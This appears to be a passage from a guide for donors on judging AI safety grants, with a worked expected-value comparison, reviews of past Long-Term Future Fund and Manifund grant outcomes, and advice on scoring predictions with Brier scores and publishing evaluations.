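1. **Name an outcome that a stranger could check, with a date.** For Maya, it could be that an AI company or government institute uses her test in a published evaluation by the end of 2028.
2. **Estimate the chance with the gift.** The donor gives her project a 33% chance of being good and thinks somebody would use a good test 60% of the time. That makes 20%.
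3. **Estimate the chance without it.** If there is a 25% chance that someone else would pay, the outcome has a 5% chance anyway.
4. **Give the outcome a value weight.** Set one project's outcome at 1 and ask how many of those the donor would trade for one of the other's.
5. **Write down a range.** Repeat the calculation with pessimistic inputs, then with optimistic ones.
6. **Find the input that would change the choice.**

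Suppose the other finalist is a policy group that wants a parliamentary committee to adopt its proposal for testing AI models.

| | Maya's test | Policy group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance without the gift | 5% | 40% |
| Chance with the gift | 20% | 44% |
| Gain in points | 15 | 4 |
| Value weight | 1 | 3 |
| Gain × weight | 15 | 12 |
| Range | 2 to 32 | 0 to 30 |

Maya is slightly ahead, but the ranges overlap almost completely, so her lead of 3 means very little by itself. Two inputs could easily reverse it. One is the value weight. If the donor thinks the committee's decision is worth more than 3.75 uses of Maya's test, the policy group comes out ahead, and an afternoon of research won't settle that judgment.

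The other is the chance that someone else would fund Maya's project. If that chance is above 40%, the project has more than an 8% chance of achieving its outcome without the gift, so the gift adds less than 12 percentage points and the policy group is again the better choice. To refine this estimate, the donor can ask Maya which funders are still considering her proposal and when they will decide.

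## Checking how past advice turned out

Hardly anyone has published a check on whether AI safety donation advice led to good results. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants before it closed, and the main outside review of their outcomes covers 23. Nobody seems to have published a comparable review of a recommendation list.

### Sempere's review of 23 grants

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked what came of the grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, after recipients had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each recipient on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and judged whether the project had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable.

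| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six projects in the last category also succeeded, the share would be 74%. That is plausible, because when Sempere followed up on some of the grants he had found nothing about, he learned that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because he might have had a conflict of interest.

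Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%. He found this a little disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One commenter's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. Another noted that the categories wouldn't show whether a single grant had done 99% of the good, and Sempere agreed that this was a weakness.

Sempere published only two of the individual evaluations. One was of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles for his YouTube channel. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant and 107,000 in the two years after it, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, though he didn't know whether any viewers had become researchers or donors. The other was of a community centre in Moscow, which he rated mostly on its organiser's own account. Some of the fund's managers saw the full version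 and found it at least somewhat useful.

### One failure picked by a critic

In July 2022, the same fund gave a company called Lone Pine Games $100,000 to make a video game about why an AI might resist being switched off. *Review of past grants* looked for the game in 2024, almost two years later, and found no trace of it.

The manager who evaluated the application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect. He added that most early projects of this kind fail, and the fund had approved it when money was unusually plentiful. Another manager said that recipients report progress every six months and that he believed the company had put in the promised hours. The fund hadn't paid in stages, and he was reluctant to demand money back when nobody had defined satisfactory progress in advance.

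The critic mentioned "numerous other cases, many even worse", but didn't list them. One failed game isn't enough to tell how often the fund's grants failed, but it does show that outsiders had no easy way to find out. A commenter who had looked into this in 2022 wrote that EA Funds had received about $50 million and never published an assessment of its grants after making them. A manager said the fund had commissioned some reviews but was unhappy with the results.

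The Transformative AI Fund promises to include an impact assessment in its quarterly reports. Giving What We Can is due to evaluate the fund in early 2027, but the fund's first grants will be only a few months old by then, which is too soon to tell whether they worked.

### Manifund's returns

Manifund reviewed its early regrants this year while raising money for its next programme, and wrote that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". One example is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (secretly pursuing their own aims). Three regrantors gave Apollo $335,000 between August and December 2023. Manifund estimates that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026, and that this implies a roughly tenfold return.

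Its most striking figure is for Timaeus, a research group that studies how AI models develop during training. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in 2023, its first research funding. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats this like an investment in a young company:

1. Donors gave Timaeus $599,700 in total in 2023.
2. This June, Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.
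3. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million.
4. Dividing $32 million by $599,700 gives a 53-fold return.
5. Multiplied by 53, the $143,000 becomes $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund's regranting programme had ever spent.

The 20% is a guess, which Manifund considers conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. At 10%, the return would be 27-fold. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. At 20%, counting only the other $108 million lowers the return to 36-fold and the value of Manifund's share to about $5.15 million, just short of what the programme had spent.

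The calculation pools all the donations from 2023, so Manifund gets no credit for being early. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $455,000 later that year, gets the same 53-fold return.

### Why later funding is a poor measure of success

The $160 million and Apollo's $20 million pay for work that funders hope will be useful, so neither sum is a safety result. Apollo's investors may also care about sales, since Apollo Research (2026) announced a separate team to build products, starting with software for monitoring AI agents.

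Later funders may also have given partly because earlier ones did. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting?* says that two regrantors added money for Timaeus because Evan Hubinger, another regrantor, had funded and endorsed it. Jesse Hoogland, the founder of Timaeus, is "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support played a significant role in winning later grants. The extra money is a benefit if Timaeus does good work, but grants influenced by earlier support aren't independent evidence that it does. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, so the 53-fold return depends on one funder's opinion.

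Timaeus might also have grown without Manifund. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a 2025 review for Manifund, Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its other funding anyway, but credited the regrantors with helping it start several months sooner and with more financial security. Manifund argues that a few months could matter enormously if AI is about to start automating its own research. If so, Manifund should try to estimate the value of those months rather than of a fifth of Resolution's grant. Apollo already had $2 million from larger funders, and Manifund admits that this makes its grant less exciting.

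Finally, Manifund chose the examples itself, asking Claude to rank its past grants and picking six of the top eight. Its public list covers 201 projects. If each had a 2% chance of attracting a lot of money by luck alone, four would do so on average. Manifund's defence, like Austin Chen's case for seed investment, is that a few big successes can make up for many failures, but checking this still requires a good measure of how much the successes achieved.

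Richardson's review was more balanced, covering three regrants that Richardson liked and three that seemed a poor fit for the programme. One of the latter was $250,000 that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave to a publishing project at his own organisation. But Manifund's head stressed that these three weren't necessarily bad grants, so the review didn't include a clear failure.

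Manifund suggests that donors choose funders by returns like these. That would reward regrantors for predicting what Coefficient Giving will fund next, and the unusual projects that only regrantors would support would count as failures.

A better argument for the Apollo grant than the company's valuation is that one regrantor's reasons for it have held up well. Tristan Hume, whose reasons Manifund published in 2023, liked the founders' earlier research and wanted more people to work on tests for dangerous abilities. Apollo has since built some of the first tests for scheming and has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release.

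### Fairer measures, and who has used them

A reviewer can start by counting every grant, as Sempere did for two rounds, apart from the five grants he set aside. Manifund's public list would let anyone do the same for its regrants, and a random sample of 30 would be more informative than the six best.

**Setting goals in advance** stops a funder from deciding afterwards what counts as success. Coefficient Giving's staff often write predictions when they recommend a grant, such as a 70% chance that a charity will have staff in two more countries by a given date. They can score each prediction with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

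*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports an average Brier score of 0.217 across 743 predictions by Open Philanthropy staff, only somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. The predictions covered all of the organisation's causes, including vaccines and hen welfare, so they don't show how well it predicts the results of AI safety grants. Staff mostly spent seconds or minutes on each forecast. In the eight predictions where they were more than 90% confident, they were right only slightly more than half the time. They also usually scored their own forecasts, and hundreds more were overdue for scoring.

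GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a similar check on 198 forecasts. The events its researchers rated as likely happened slightly less often than they expected, and those they rated as unlikely happened slightly more often. Some forecasts came due before GiveWell had the data to score them, usually because projects ran late.

Outside graders have less reason to be lenient. One commenter on the video game suggested that the Long-Term Future Fund spend 2% of its grant money on outside grading. If the fund granted $1 million a year, that would provide $60,000 to review three years of grants.

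The hardest comparison is with refused applicants. Li did this for American health research by tracking papers from rejected applications, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent for AI safety. Outsiders can't make this comparison for the Long-Term Future Fund because it disguised the borderline cases it wrote about.

A fund could privately check how its decisions turned out by comparing projects just above its funding threshold with projects just below. Suppose 14 of the 40 projects just above the threshold met their goals, as did 10 of the 40 just below. The two groups were about equally promising, so the gap of 10 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much funding raised the success rate. With so few projects, though, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

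### A record for the $20,000 donor

Suppose the invented donor gives Maya the $20,000 for her test this month. Before sending the money, they should spend half an hour writing down why they chose her, which facts they checked themselves and what they took on trust. Then they add a few predictions, each with a date:

| Prediction | Probability | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya releases a working version by 30 September 2027 | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
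| Another research group publishes results from it by 31 March 2028 | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| An AI company or government institute uses it in a published evaluation by 31 December 2028 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

GiveWell's experience is a reason to allow for delays. If Maya expects to finish in June, September is a safer date for the forecast.

The donor should also write down the conditions for giving again. For example, they might give more in late 2027 if the first version works, Maya has told them about serious problems without a reminder, and she still needs money. A grant from a bigger fund shouldn't be one of the conditions, though it may change how much she needs.

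A friend should get a copy now and do the scoring later, so that the donor can't quietly reinterpret a vague prediction.

If Maya releases the test on time but nobody else uses it, the donor's average score is 0.07, which is excellent. If all three predictions come true, the score is 0.41, which is much worse than always saying 50%. The Brier score measures how well the donor judged the odds, so the donor needs to record separately whether the project did any good.

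Three predictions about one project are too few to show much about the donor's judgement, especially since they tend to succeed or fail together. Patterns may appear over several years. A donor who keeps saying 90% but is right only 70% of the time will have an average Brier score of 0.25, no better than someone who says 50% every time.

The donor can also spend perhaps another hour making predictions about the three finalists they turned down, which is a small version of the comparison that funds haven't published. If the policy group raises the same $20,000 elsewhere within a month, the donor's gift would probably have added little there. If all three do much better than Maya without the donor's money, the donor should find out what they missed.

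### Publishing a bad result

Making results public can improve the next decision. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, a Manifund regrantor recalls examining their reasoning much more closely than they had for private donations, partly to avoid looking foolish in front of their peers.

But the recipient has more to lose from a published evaluation than the donor does, since in a field this small a future employer might well read it. Sempere (2021), in *Measure is unceasing*, describes options ranging from publishing every evaluation to publishing only the totals. He chose to publish the totals and two examples, one about a fairly public figure and one about a person whose permission he asked. He worried that a bad review could hurt researchers who had taken a sensible risk, and that a mistaken one could do them disproportionate harm.

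Keeping everything private has a cost too, because the next donor may fund the same idea without knowing that it failed. The donor can limit the harm in a few ways:

- **Agree on the rules before giving.** Maya can then decline the money if she doesn't want a public review.
- **Show her the draft.** Sempere thought a right of reply would add a lot of work to a large review, but for one grant it takes a couple of emails.
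- **Describe only what the donor knows.** "I found no published results" is safer than "she produced nothing", as Sempere's follow-ups showed.
- **Pool results if she objects.** Ten donors with three predictions each could publish 30 scores without naming any project.

If Maya agrees, the public note can be short: "I gave this project $20,000 and thought there was a 30% chance that another group would publish results from the test by March 2028. No other group did. Maya delivered the test on time, but I should have asked more groups whether they wanted it."
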